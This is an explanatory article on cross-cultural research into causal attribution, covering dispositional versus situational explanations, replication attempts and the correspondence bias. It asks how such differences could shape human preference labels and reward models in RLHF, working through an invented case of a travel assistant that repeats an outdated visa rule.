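# Cultural variation in causal attribution and its effect on human feedback for AI

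## Explaining behaviour and training models on human feedback

Causal attribution is a person's judgement of what caused an act or an outcome. Macmillan's textbook chapter *4.2 Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* gives the example of an employer who sees an employee arrive late and blames either laziness or tough circumstances. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the late 1950s and have compared them between countries for several decades.

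Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of which response is better. These people, called annotators, often have to decide, explicitly or not, whether a bad result came from the model, the user, the instructions or the circumstances. If people in different countries tend to decide this differently, they may also judge responses differently, and a model trained on their judgements may pick up the difference. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but rarely all of them together.

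### A missed flight

In an invented case, a traveller pastes a paragraph about entry rules, saved from a website two years ago, into a travel assistant that runs on a language model. According to the paragraph, citizens of the traveller's country need no visa. The government has since changed the rule. The model repeats the old rule, the airline refuses boarding, and the traveller misses the flight.

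Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, got stuck at an airport in Chile and missed a conference after ChatGPT wrongly told him he needed no visa. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), lists the false information as the direct cause of the harm. That explanation is marked as AI-generated, so an AI system seems to have produced the attribution. An Australian minister mentioned a case with the same details in *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily*, a transcript from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The minister also cited a survey of 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30, a third of whom had used AI to plan travel abroad.

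A Spanish couple had similar trouble on the way to Puerto Rico, and the public was less kind. Ata reports in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral* that ChatGPT correctly told them they needed no visa but apparently left out the electronic travel authorisation they did need. One viewer wrote that people who rely entirely on ChatGPT for such a trip get what they deserve. Others thought the couple had asked the wrong question.

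The OECD entry is about what caused the harm, while the viewers are mostly talking about blame, so the two do not really contradict each other. What the model will do next time is a separate question.

The invented case has several causes. The traveller would probably have caught the flight if the pasted paragraph had been absent, if the model had questioned it, if the developer had chosen to connect the assistant to an official source, or if the government had not changed the rule. A causal attribution picks out one of these causes or ranks them.

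People usually need more than a cause to assign blame. Hardly anyone would blame the government for changing its visa rule, though the change was as necessary to the missed flight as anything else. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, imagine two nephews who break two equally expensive vases at their aunt's house. The one who did it by accident gets a reprimand, and the one who did it on purpose gets a much harsher punishment. Fritz Heider, the psychologist who founded this field of research, thought of personal causation as a scale. A First Look, a companion site to a communication textbook, describes five positions on it, starting with association, which means only being nearby when something bad happens. The airline agent at the gate belongs there. The other positions take into account whether a person produced the outcome, could have foreseen it, intended it, or had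 circumstances that justified it. Surely the developer of a travel assistant could foresee that visa rules change but did not intend anyone to miss a flight.

Neither determines what someone expects the model to do next. Someone may blame the traveller entirely and still expect the model to repeat the next stale paragraph that a user gives it. Someone else may blame the developer harshly but expect no repeat, because the developer will now connect the assistant to a visa database. Bernard Weiner, one of the psychologists who built on Heider, provided a way to distinguish these judgements. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* explains that, besides asking whether a cause lies inside or outside the actor, he asked whether it is stable and whether anyone can control it. Stability mainly affects what people expect next, and control mainly affects whom they blame and how much.

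### Disposition and situation

Fritz Heider (1896–1988), an Austrian who spent most of his career in the United States, first studied attribution in how people perceive objects. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, trace the idea to his 1920 dissertation on how people get from their sensations to the objects that cause them. For example, sunlight reflected from a house reaches the eye, but people report seeing the house rather than the sunlight. Heider used the word "attribution" for this step from an effect back to its source. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), he extended the idea to how observers explain a person's actions, which they trace to something in the person or in the surroundings.

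Later psychologists divided this into two kinds of attribution. A dispositional attribution explains an act by lasting features of the actor, such as character or ability, while a situational attribution explains it by circumstances, such as orders, pressure or context. Gilbert and Malone compare the observer's task to finding out whether a balloon holds helium by subtracting the effect of the wind from its rise and seeing what is left.

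The comparison implies that observers should not attribute an act to the actor's disposition when another plausible cause, such as strong pressure from the situation, is present. Edward Jones and Keith Davis first formalised this rule in 1965, and Harold Kelley extended it in 1967 as the discounting principle. In the visa case, the pasted paragraph is such a cause. Many assistants given that text would have answered "no visa", so the answer is weak evidence that this assistant is bad at visa rules. People often break the rule and infer that an act reflects the actor's real attitude or traits even when the situation forced it. Psychologists call this correspondence bias.

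Kelley also described evidence that would help to decide between the causes: whether other actors do the same thing, whether this actor does it in response to other things, and whether it happens every time. This evidence is slow to gather about people, but a developer could gather it about a model in an afternoon by pasting the same paragraph into other assistants, giving this assistant other outdated documents, and running each test a hundred times. If only this assistant repeats outdated text, and it does so with every document, the cause is probably the model. If every assistant repeats this paragraph but questions the other documents, the paragraph is the more likely cause. An annotator who looks at a single exchange can't make any of these comparisons.

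According to Malle and Ickes, the two-way split is not very faithful to Heider. He used "dispositions" to mean motives, intentions and feelings as well as traits, and the distinction that mattered most to him was between intentional and unintentional behaviour. Malle, in *Celebrated Insights, Many of Them Misunderstood*, likewise objects that readers have falsely credited Heider with making the person–situation split the core of how people understand behaviour. Reisenzein and Rudolph, in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, report that the field grew out of a selective reading of Heider's book by Jones, Kelley and Weiner. They attribute the neglect of people's reasons for acting partly to misreading and partly to a lack of communication between psychologists and philosophers, who had models of such reasons from the 1960s. Heider may also be partly at fault, since Malle and Ickes concede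 that he never worked out the attribution of motives in much detail.

This history affects what the studies measure. Malle and Ickes complain that the research amounted to asking people how far "traits" and "the situation" influenced an act. If someone explains a woman's act by saying that she wanted to help her brother, the answer fits neither scale well, because her wish is inside her but is not a trait, and her brother's need is outside her. Two groups could therefore give different ratings because they see different causes, or because they sort such answers differently.

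### When the actor is a language model

People readily explain the behaviour of things that are not people. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric figures, and almost all of them described the figures as agents that loved, fought and made up. Malle and Ickes caution that Heider had planned the film as a story about a bully and two lovers or friends, so the viewers may have understood his story rather than projected one of their own. Chatbots prompt similar explanations because their developers train them to converse. One of the stranded Spaniards joked that ChatGPT had misled her in revenge for her insults, a strongly dispositional attribution.

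The split between disposition and situation carries over to a model roughly as follows.

| Side | Part of the system | In the visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The model's training and the character it produced | A habit of repeating supplied text without checking its date |
| Situation | User prompt | The traveller's question and its wording |
| Situation | Supplied documents | The outdated paragraph |
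| Situation | System prompt: standing instructions from the developer, which users usually do not see | An instruction to answer from the user's own documents |
| Situation | The developer's other choices | No connection to an official visa database |

The distinction between inner and outer causes fits AI models imperfectly, because attribution theories treat the human skin as the boundary, as Gilbert and Malone note, and a model has no skin. The developer's choices count as part of the situation when the model answers, but the developer also chose how to train the model. "The model is careless" and "the company trained it carelessly" may describe the same fact, yet the first sounds like a dispositional attribution and the second blames the company. A questionnaire that offers only "the AI" and "the circumstances" would leave respondents to decide which of the two includes training.

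Heider also distinguished why an outcome came about from why an actor did something, which are easy to confuse here. The traveller's old paragraph may best explain why the trip failed, while the model's training may best explain why the model stated the old rule so confidently.

### From a label to a trained model

When one person decides that another is careless, the judgement does not make the other person any more or less careful. With a language model it can, because developers use such judgements to change the model. The RLHF Book, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. The developer first trains a model that merely continues text to answer questions in the manner of an assistant. The feedback process then runs in this order:

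1. The developer picks a prompt, for instance the traveller's question with the old paragraph attached.
2. The model writes two responses. Response A states that the traveller needs no visa. Response B gives the same rule but warns that the paragraph is two years old and suggests checking with the embassy.
3. An annotator records which response is better. This record is a preference label.
4. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score.
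5. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Annotators' labels take different forms. In *Lecture 8*, from a course on the same material, Lambert describes a five-point scale on which annotators may call two responses about equal, and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which has no midpoint, so annotators must prefer one. In practice almost every developer then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected", which leaves out the reason for the choice. Developers can collect written critiques instead, but according to Lambert they seldom do so extensively. They also give annotators detailed instructions, which outsiders rarely get to see. These instructions could specify how to treat a user's own mistake, which would leave less room for the annotator's own view of who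 was at fault.

To get from labels to scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, then

P(B preferred to A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A))).

If the reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that a rater prefers B is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10.5 and 11.5 would also give 73%.

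Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls it logistic regression on reward differences. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks B and 1.31 if the annotator picks A. The unexpected label, A, also pushes the two scores about 2.7 times as hard.

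*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the score as standing for whatever aspects of the response the annotator happens to be using. Lambert includes the annotator's psychology and culture among the things that this single number compresses. He also points out that the classical theorem justifying putting preferences on one scale assumes they are stable and consistent, whereas annotators' preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. These points concern how the method works and leave open how much of any real reward model comes from culture.

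A judgement about causes could influence the third step. One annotator may prefer A because they think that the traveller supplied the wrong rule, that A did as the traveller asked, and that B is fussy. Another may prefer B because they think a travel assistant ought to catch this kind of mistake. The reward model then receives one vote each way. Two annotators could also cast identical votes while holding opposite views of who was at fault. The annotators see only two pieces of text, not the missed flight, so they have to imagine the harm they are judging.

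Labels can come from other AI models or automatic checks as well as from people, and some methods train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. An automatic check could compare the visa answer with an official database, but there is no such database for how much a model should doubt what its user has pasted in.

### What "culture" stands for

In most studies that compare attributions, "culture" means the country where the participants live. Sometimes it means the language in which they answer, or an ethnic group within one country. Country is popular because one question is enough to record it. But countries also differ in language, schooling, religion, law, income and familiarity with questionnaires, and any of these could explain a difference between two national samples.

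Researchers often classify countries as individualistic, where people are said to see themselves mainly as independent, or collectivistic, where they are said to see themselves more as members of groups. Simply Psychology sums up the best-known finding as a preference for dispositional explanations that is strongest in individualistic samples. Nobody has tested a whole culture, and much of psychology rests on samples from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. Preference data are similarly skewed. Gârbacea (2026) observes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that current datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western, educated people.

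Even when two countries differ on average, an annotator's country is a poor guide to how that annotator will explain an event such as a missed flight. For example, people in country X might score an average of half a standard deviation higher than people in country Y on a measure of dispositional attribution. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve of the same width, a randomly chosen person from X will score higher than a randomly chosen person from Y only about 64% of the time.

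The same difference may still matter when many labels are combined. If annotators preferred the cautious response B whenever their score was above Y's average, half of the annotators in Y would choose B, compared with 69% in X. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained only on labels from Y would score the two responses equally, while one trained only on labels from X would score B about 0.8 higher. Both the numbers and the link from attribution to preference are invented for illustration.

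Even if people in more individualistic countries give more dispositional explanations on average, the more individualistic people within any one country may not give more of them than their compatriots. Gârbacea has a related worry that reward models fit an "average user" who matches no real person particularly well.

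## Explaining an act by the person or by the situation

Psychologists once thought that people everywhere tend to attribute other people's actions to their character. As Magid, Sarkol and Mesoudi (2017) note in *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity*, this belief was based on studies of Western participants. Similar studies of people in India and China cast doubt on it in the 1980s and 1990s.

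### The founding studies

In *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (1984), Joan Miller compared Americans with Hindus in India. She asked children and adults to explain another person's behaviour, and sorted their explanations into those about the person, such as personality or attitude, and those about the situation. Each participant's score was the share of these explanations that were about the person, so three person explanations and one situation explanation would give a score of 75%.

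The Americans scored higher than the Indians, and the gap was wider among adults than among children, according to the caption of a Macmillan textbook chart, *Cultural difference in making attributions*. A psychology blog, *CULTURAL DIFFERENCES*, adds that Miller found few significant differences at ages eight and eleven. With age, the Americans gave more dispositional explanations and the Indians more situational ones. This looks like a habit people learn as they grow up. But Miller compared different people of different ages, so the Indian adults may have differed from the children because India had changed between their childhoods.

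A lower score also doesn't always mean that an adult said less about character. An adult who mentions character once scores 50% if they mention circumstances once, and 25% if they mention circumstances three times.

Ten years later, Morris and Peng (1994) compared Americans and Chinese people in three studies in *Culture and cause*. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known of these, which used cartoon fish. A blue fish joined a group of other fish, swam away from them, or swam on until the group caught up with it. Students in both countries then rated how much something inside or outside the fish had influenced its movement. The Chinese students leaned towards outside causes and the Americans towards inside ones.

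The students also watched scenes with a circle and a rectangle, and for these scenes students from the two countries did not differ. Morris and Peng concluded that the difference applies to social events and not to causes in general.

It is unclear which side of that line a language model falls on. Most research on the subject assumes that people reason differently about physical, biological and social events, according to *Causal Cognition and Culture*, an Oxford handbook chapter. An annotator who thinks of the visa assistant as a machine that copied a paragraph may explain its mistake much as they would explain the movement of a rolling ball, in which case the fish study gives no reason to expect a national difference. An annotator who thinks of it as a careless adviser is closer to the students watching the fish, and the same person could probably switch between these views within an hour.

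Morris and Peng used real murders for their other two studies. A Chinese physics student in Iowa had shot his academic supervisor and several other people, and an American postal worker had shot his boss. English-language newspapers wrote more about the killers' dispositions, such as their psychological problems, while Chinese-language newspapers published in the United States wrote more about circumstances, such as strained relationships. The researchers compiled 28 possible causes from these reports, 9 dispositional and 19 situational, and asked American and Chinese physics graduate students to rate how important each was.

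The Americans gave more weight to dispositional causes than the Chinese students did, and less to situational causes. They also gave disposition more weight in explaining the Chinese killer's actions than the American killer's, whereas the Chinese students made no such distinction. The two groups disagreed about whether different circumstances could have prevented the murders.

### Adding causes without giving any up

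Some psychologists drew a strong conclusion from this. *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume, lists the "fundamental attribution error" among the phenomena that do not occur in India, China and Japan. This is an older term for roughly the same thing as correspondence bias.

Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) reviewed the evidence and concluded, more modestly, that dispositional thinking is widespread across cultures, including in East Asia. In their account, East Asians differ mainly because they believe more strongly that context matters. They also see dispositions as easier to change and the person as part of a broad social setting. As a result, they are more likely than Westerners to avoid correspondence bias, but only when the constraints of the situation are easy to notice.

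If this account is right, the way a researcher asks the question can affect the result. Suppose a Korean and an American annotator both consider the visa assistant careless, but the Korean also thinks that the outdated paragraph misled it. If they rated the assistant and the circumstances on separate scales, they would agree on the assistant and differ only on the circumstances. On a single scale running from "the assistant" to "the circumstances", the Korean would have to answer closer to the middle, and would appear to hold the assistant less responsible for the error. Miller's ratio would create the same false impression.

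On this account, the difference between the two annotators would also depend on what they can see. It would be larger when the interface shows the old paragraph, with its date in bold, next to the answer, and smaller when it shows only the answer. Both predictions are inferred from studies of how people explain other people's behavior.

### Repeating the studies

Many well-known findings in psychology, including differences between countries, have failed to replicate. Cao, Carstensen and colleagues (2024) repeated older experiments in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*. Participants described pictures from memory, judged the sizes of circles, drew themselves and their friends as circles, and chose between stickers. Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024) report in *Cognitive diversity in context* that only 5 of the 12 tasks gave robust differences in the expected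 direction, a rate they consider normal for psychology.

In one of the tasks, taken from Morris and Peng, adults read a crime story and explained the criminal's motives, and the original difference appeared again. Carstensen and colleagues cite the result as a replication, and Wang and colleagues, who had no part in it, describe the differences as similar to those of 1994. The crime-story finding is therefore among the more reliable ones in a field where more than half of the tasks did not replicate.

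Whether a study finds cultural differences may still depend on who takes part. *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication* reports another attempt to replicate US–China differences, with university students recruited through chains of acquaintances, and found few. Students at large universities in the two countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their compatriots, which would also be a concern for anyone recruiting annotators from that group.

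Carstensen and colleagues then recruited 240 children aged 3 to 12, half in China and half in the US, and kept 225 after exclusions. In short stories told over a video call, two children both jumped into a pool and stayed away from a bicycle. The experimenter asked, for instance, whether Kelly had not played on the bicycle because she was the kind of person who gets scared or because the bicycle was dangerous. The Chinese children gave 0.82 situational explanations on average and the US children 0.58. If the two countries did not differ, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty.

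Both children in the story avoid the bicycle, so there is probably something wrong with it, just as a developer would suspect the pasted paragraph if every assistant repeated it. The US children were therefore neglecting evidence to some extent. Situational explanations became more common with age in both countries, which does not match Miller's finding that Americans give more dispositional explanations as they grow up. Older children may be better at using the evidence in the story.

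In another part of the experiment, each child chose one of five dinosaur stickers, four of which were the same colour. The odd one out was chosen by 76% of the Chinese children and 61% of the US children, although previous research had suggested that Americans would favour it. The Chinese children did not choose stickers in the supposedly collectivist way, even though they explained behaviour that way.

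### The murders again, in Taiwan

The most detailed criticism of Morris and Peng came from Taiwan. *Do Chinese commit neither fundamental attribution error nor ultimate attribution error?* (Lien, Chu and colleagues, 2006; title translated from Chinese) points out that the two murder stories differed in more than the killer's nationality. The student had missed out on an academic prize, owned a gun, and killed an innocent professor while a bystander pleaded with him. The postal worker had lost his job, his colleagues disliked the same boss, and employees at other post offices had also shot their superiors. The student's act looks more unusual than the postal worker's, which is a reason to blame the student's character more, wherever he comes from.

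They therefore wrote four versions, with a Taiwanese and an American killer for each story, and gave each version to 22 students at National Taiwan University. The students rated 28 causes adapted from the original list, on a scale from 1 (not a cause at all) to 7 (the most important cause). One dispositional cause was that the killer had a fragile character and broke down easily under pressure. One situational cause was that guns are easy to get in the United States.

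| Killer in the story | Average for dispositional causes | Average for situational causes |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese student | 4.71 | 4.04 |
| American student | 4.40 | 3.47 |
| Taiwanese postal worker | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| American postal worker | 3.52 | 3.76 |

Overall, these students rated dispositional causes significantly higher than situational ones, a pattern that Chinese participants supposedly lack. But the whole preference came from the student story. In the postal story, situational causes scored slightly higher, but not significantly. Changing the plot moved the dispositional scores by about a point, while changing the killer's nationality moved them by no more than a third of a point.

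Lien and colleagues give two explanations for the discrepancy with the 1994 results. The Chinese participants in the original survey were studying in the United States, far from home and with few resources, so they may have been quick to notice pressure on other people. Some may have known the student who committed the murders. The other explanation is that the stories were unequal in content.

They also question whether noticing the situation leads people to explain an act by it. Some features of a situation, such as losing a job, make an act more likely. Others, such as the strong norm in Chinese society against harming one's teacher, should hold a person back. Someone who violates such a norm was presumably unusually determined or disturbed. A person who is very sensitive to context may therefore give a *more* dispositional explanation of a serious violation than someone who ignores context.

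An annotator could reason similarly about a model. If the system prompt tells the travel assistant to rely on the user's documents, repeating the old visa rule is little evidence about the assistant itself. But if the prompt tells it to check every visa rule against an official source and it repeats the old one anyway, an annotator who reads the prompt carefully has more reason to fault the assistant than one who skips it. This is only an analogy, since nobody in the Taiwanese study judged a machine.

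The study has no American group, so it cannot rule out that Americans would prefer dispositional causes in the student story even more strongly than Taiwanese students. The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese people have no dispositional tendency, but they are consistent with the milder account of Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan. In the student story, dispositional scores rose but situational scores did not fall, so these participants did not treat the two kinds of cause as opposite ends of one scale.

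Lien and colleagues also checked whether participants divide causes between "person" and "situation" as psychologists do, which few researchers check. Half of the students classified the 28 causes, and they agreed with the psychologists about all nine dispositional ones. But more than 70% of them assigned three "situational" causes to the person: the wish for revenge, extreme loneliness, and a temporary loss of reason through anger. Psychologists had called these situational because moods pass. Rescoring the answers by the students' own classification did not change the results here, but it might have with a shorter list of causes.

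Their second study used Taiwan's 2000 presidential election. Students rated on a 100-point scale how far various causes explained the defeat of one candidate, James Soong. On average, his opponents gave his personal failings 69 points and circumstances 40, while his supporters gave them 58 and 50. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they explained the defeat of another candidate, whom neither group supported. These were students at one university explaining one event, and the average ratings of Soong's supporters and opponents differed by at least 10 points on both measures. Annotators also like some AI companies more than others, which may affect how they explain a model's behaviour.

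### Can pictures change how someone explains?

In 1997, as more than 150 years of British rule in Hong Kong were ending, Ying-yi Hong and colleagues reported that students there, who knew two cultures, explained an act differently depending on the setting. This suggests that attribution style is not a fixed trait. The researchers used cultural priming, which means showing people symbols of a culture to try to bring its habits of thought to mind. Some students saw eight American images, such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty. Others saw eight Chinese images, such as a dragon and the Great Wall, and a third group saw neutral pictures, such as clouds.

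All of them then looked at a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and rated, on a 12-point scale, whether the others were chasing it or it was leading them, with high scores meaning leading, the internal cause. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025), in *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, give the original averages as 7.22 after American pictures, 6.74 after neutral ones and 6.28 after Chinese ones. The difference between the American and Chinese pictures was fairly small. Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.38. When students explained the fish in their own words, 84% gave an internal cause after American pictures and 52% after Chinese ones.

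The finding mattered because researchers can assign pictures at random, which seemed to solve a problem with comparing countries. Countries differ in much besides culture, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up in one of them.

Two teams recently repeated the experiment and got opposite results. Wang and colleagues showed 107 students in Hong Kong two cartoons, one with a fish ahead of its group and one with a fish behind it. The students answered ten questions on a five-point scale. Internal attributions averaged 3.24 after American pictures and 2.70 after Chinese ones (*d* = 1.48). Among 272 students in mainland China, the averages were 3.33 and 2.96 (*d* = 1.06).

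They also tested 258 mainland adults born before China began to open its economy in 1978. The theory implies that symbols of a culture affect only people who know that culture well, so these adults should react less. Their averages of 3.00 and 2.89 did not differ significantly, and the effect was significantly weaker than among the students. The control group was a good idea, since earlier researchers had tested only people they already believed to be bicultural. But older people may respond less to pictures for other reasons, as the researchers admit. Mainland students who had studied abroad gave *fewer* internal attributions than the rest, which also points against the theory, although there were only 23 of them.

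Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales ran six experiments in Hong Kong with 2,671 participants in total. They preregistered all six, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it hard to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. Wang and colleagues did not preregister theirs. Each experiment after the first removed a possible reason for the previous failure. In the results below, a negative *d* means that Chinese pictures made internal explanations weaker or rarer, as the theory predicts.

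| Experiment | Participants | Main features | *d*, rating scale | *d*, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1997 | Students | Whole classes saw the same pictures | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| 1 | 369 students | Original pictures, in English | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 434 students | Newer pictures, choice of language | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 330 people aged 30 or over | Participants who had known the colonial period or its aftermath | −0.10 | −0.15 |
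| 4 | 565 people aged 18–39 | Leading fish in a different colour | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 451 people aged 18–25 | As in 4, in English only | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 522 people aged 18–65 | As in 4, in Chinese only | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The average effect on the rating scale was 0.035, opposite to the prediction, with a standard error of 0.047. The 95% range runs from about −0.06 to 0.13, where negative values are in the predicted direction, so any effect in that direction is probably tiny. The researchers estimated that each of the six experiments had a 70% to 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If such an effect existed, the chance that all six would miss it would be roughly 3 in 100,000.

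Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think the two teams' results differ so sharply because Hong Kong has changed. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who identify as Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2021, and participants in all six experiments were more confident in internal causes than the students of 1997. But this explanation does not account for the result of Wang and colleagues, who found a very large effect among Hong Kong students more than two decades after the original study. Most participants now prefer internal causes, but that does not explain the difference either, because the Chinese pictures should have lowered their scores for internal causes, and those scores had plenty of room to fall.

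Better measurement accounts for some of the gap. Averaging ten questions removes much of the noise in a single question, which raises *d*. If each question showed the original effect of 0.38 and the noise in the ten were independent, the effect for the average would be √10 (about 3.2) times as large, or 1.2. Real questions about the same fish share some noise, so the true gain would be smaller. Averaging also cannot turn an effect of zero into one of 1.48.

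Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Wang and colleagues gave them a strong hint by asking, just before the fish task, which country each picture symbolised. But participants in the first Hong Kong replication had at least as strong a hint, since they wrote ten statements about American or Chinese culture, and they showed no effect.

The six failed attempts deserve more weight because they involved far more people, varied the method and followed plans made in advance. However, the researchers had not planned to exclude people who had taken part before, but did, and most sessions took place online. Some pictures may also be out of date. Young people in Hong Kong, for example, may no longer know Mr Bean, one of the Western icons. Still, an effect that disappears with such small changes would be of little practical use even if it were real.

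Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales themselves doubt that the original was a false positive, because other teams found similar effects in the early 2000s. Magid and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.34 across 67 experiments. These experiments tried to make people think of themselves as more independent or more connected, mostly by having them circle words such as "I" or "we". Such averages tend to be too high, because journals publish successes more readily than failures. When Magid and colleagues had people play economic games or fold origami, alone or in groups, they found no convincing effect on any of their measures, which did not include attribution.

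Researchers also disagree about who should respond to priming. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Martin and Shao (2016) in which people who came to a second culture later in life gave more external explanations after seeing Chinese pictures than after seeing Australian ones. The pictures did not change the explanations of people who had grown up with both cultures. Wang and colleagues suspect that Hong Kong students also count as having grown up with both, but the explanations of the Hong Kong students in their own study changed a great deal.

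These experiments give little support for the idea that a bilingual annotator judges as a Chinese person when the task is in Chinese and as an American when it is in English. They tested the effect of pictures rather than language. Two of the six were only in English and one was only in Chinese, but the participants also differed in age and recruitment, so comparing those experiments would not isolate the effect of language. Until someone randomly assigns the language of a labelling task, it is safest to assume that one bilingual annotator does not supply both a Chinese and an American view.

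### Countries and individuals

A difference between countries need not appear between individuals within them. Na and colleagues (2010) tested whether it does, using ten measures of how independent or connected people feel and ten of how far they think in terms of separate objects or whole contexts. According to Carstensen and colleagues, the study found little evidence that consistent differences between individuals underlie the differences between groups. Someone who scored as "Western" on one measure did not reliably do so on the others.

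Two traits can differ between countries without being correlated among people within each country. The Dutch are taller than the Portuguese and cycle more, but nobody expects tall Dutch people to cycle more than short ones, because the two national differences arose separately. The same may be true of attribution and individualism. In an earlier comparison of Taiwanese, Hong Kong and American students, cited by Lien and colleagues, participants' attributions were unrelated to how strongly they held individualist or collectivist values. In all three of Wang and colleagues' samples, internal attributions had almost no correlation (between −0.02 and 0.07) with seeing oneself as changeable and contradictory, another supposedly East Asian habit of mind. However, the questionnaire measuring this view of oneself was unreliable, so the study could have missed a modest correlation.

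A developer therefore can't use a short test of individualism to infer how annotators will explain a model's mistakes, and has to ask them about mistakes directly.

### Outside East Asia and North America

Most of this evidence compares the United States with China or its neighbours. Miller's Indian study is the main exception among the founding work.

 

Other studies of India concern how people describe others rather than how they explain others' actions. Wang and colleagues cite research in which Westerners described others by traits that supposedly hold in every situation more than people from India and Africa did. Calling a colleague "stubborn" is not the same as explaining a particular quarrel by stubbornness, but it makes that explanation easier to reach.

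Comparisons within a single country are especially useful because they hold more of the background constant. Magid and colleagues describe a study in Turkey whose participants shared an ethnic group, language and level of education. People from a herding community gave more independent answers in tests of perception, reasoning and categorisation than people from farming and fishing communities. The tests did not cover attribution, so they show only that habits of thought can vary between neighbouring communities.

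People of higher socio-economic status give more dispositional explanations in both Western and non-Western countries, according to research that Magid and colleagues cite. A developer who compares labels from well-paid graduates in California with labels from low-paid online workers in India could therefore easily mistake a difference between classes for a difference between countries.

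## Inferring traits and predicting what comes next

People who prefer to explain an act by its circumstances may still infer a lasting attitude in the person who did it. For example, a reader may say that a student wrote an essay praising Fidel Castro because the exam required it, and still guess that the student rather likes Castro.

### The assigned essay

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by a student at another university. Some answers defended Castro and others attacked him. The researchers told some readers that the writer had been free to take either side, and others that the exam question had dictated the side. Each reader then answered ten attitude questions as they thought the writer would, which produced a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly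 for him).

| What readers believed | Score after pro-Castro essay | Score after anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question dictated the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If the exam question fully determined what the writer wrote, the essay would be no evidence of the writer's opinion, and the gap in the second row should be zero. The readers only cut the gap in half. They also disagreed about the assigned pro-Castro essay. Some took it at face value and others almost ignored it, so its scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the other groups.

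A small gap need not be a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of students support Castro and would all write a pro-Castro essay, while a fifth of his opponents would refuse. Supporters would then make up (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.8), or about 38%, of the students who hand in the essay. The essay therefore justifies a slight inference about its writer, raising the probability of support from 33% to 38%.

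Jones and Harris had similar doubts and ran two more experiments. In the second, the essay became the opening speech of a college debate, where people often argue for things they do not believe. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech recognized that the writer had little freedom, rating it about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. The gap in estimated attitudes was still about 18 points for assigned speeches, compared with 35 for chosen ones. Having to write an assigned speech themselves first did not make readers more cautious. In the third experiment, 121 men listened to recorded speeches about racial segregation by a speaker who had received a list of ready-made arguments. The content of the speech again affected their estimates.

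The essay task has an advantage over the studies of explanation because its right answer is roughly known. When someone else picks the side, readers should give nearly the same estimate of the writer's opinion whichever side the essay argues. Nobody knows how much of a murder is due to the murderer's character, so a researcher studying explanations of murder can show that two groups differ but not which of them is wrong.

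### Americans and Japanese

Miyamoto and Kitayama (2002), in *Cultural Variation in Correspondence Bias*, gave a similar task to 58 American and 49 Japanese undergraduates. The essays were about the death penalty, and the students rated the writer's real attitude from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour). Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, give the original averages:

| Students | Assigned essay in favour | Assigned essay against | *d* |
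|---|---|---|---|
| American | 10.82 | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Japanese | 9.27 | 7.02 | 0.74 |

If one reader of each essay were picked at random, the reader of the essay in favour would give the higher rating about 96% of the time among the Americans and 70% among the Japanese. The groups were small, so the 95% ranges for the effect size are wide, from 1.46 to 3.49 for the Americans and from −0.12 to 1.59 for the Japanese. The difference between the two countries' effect sizes could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.1.

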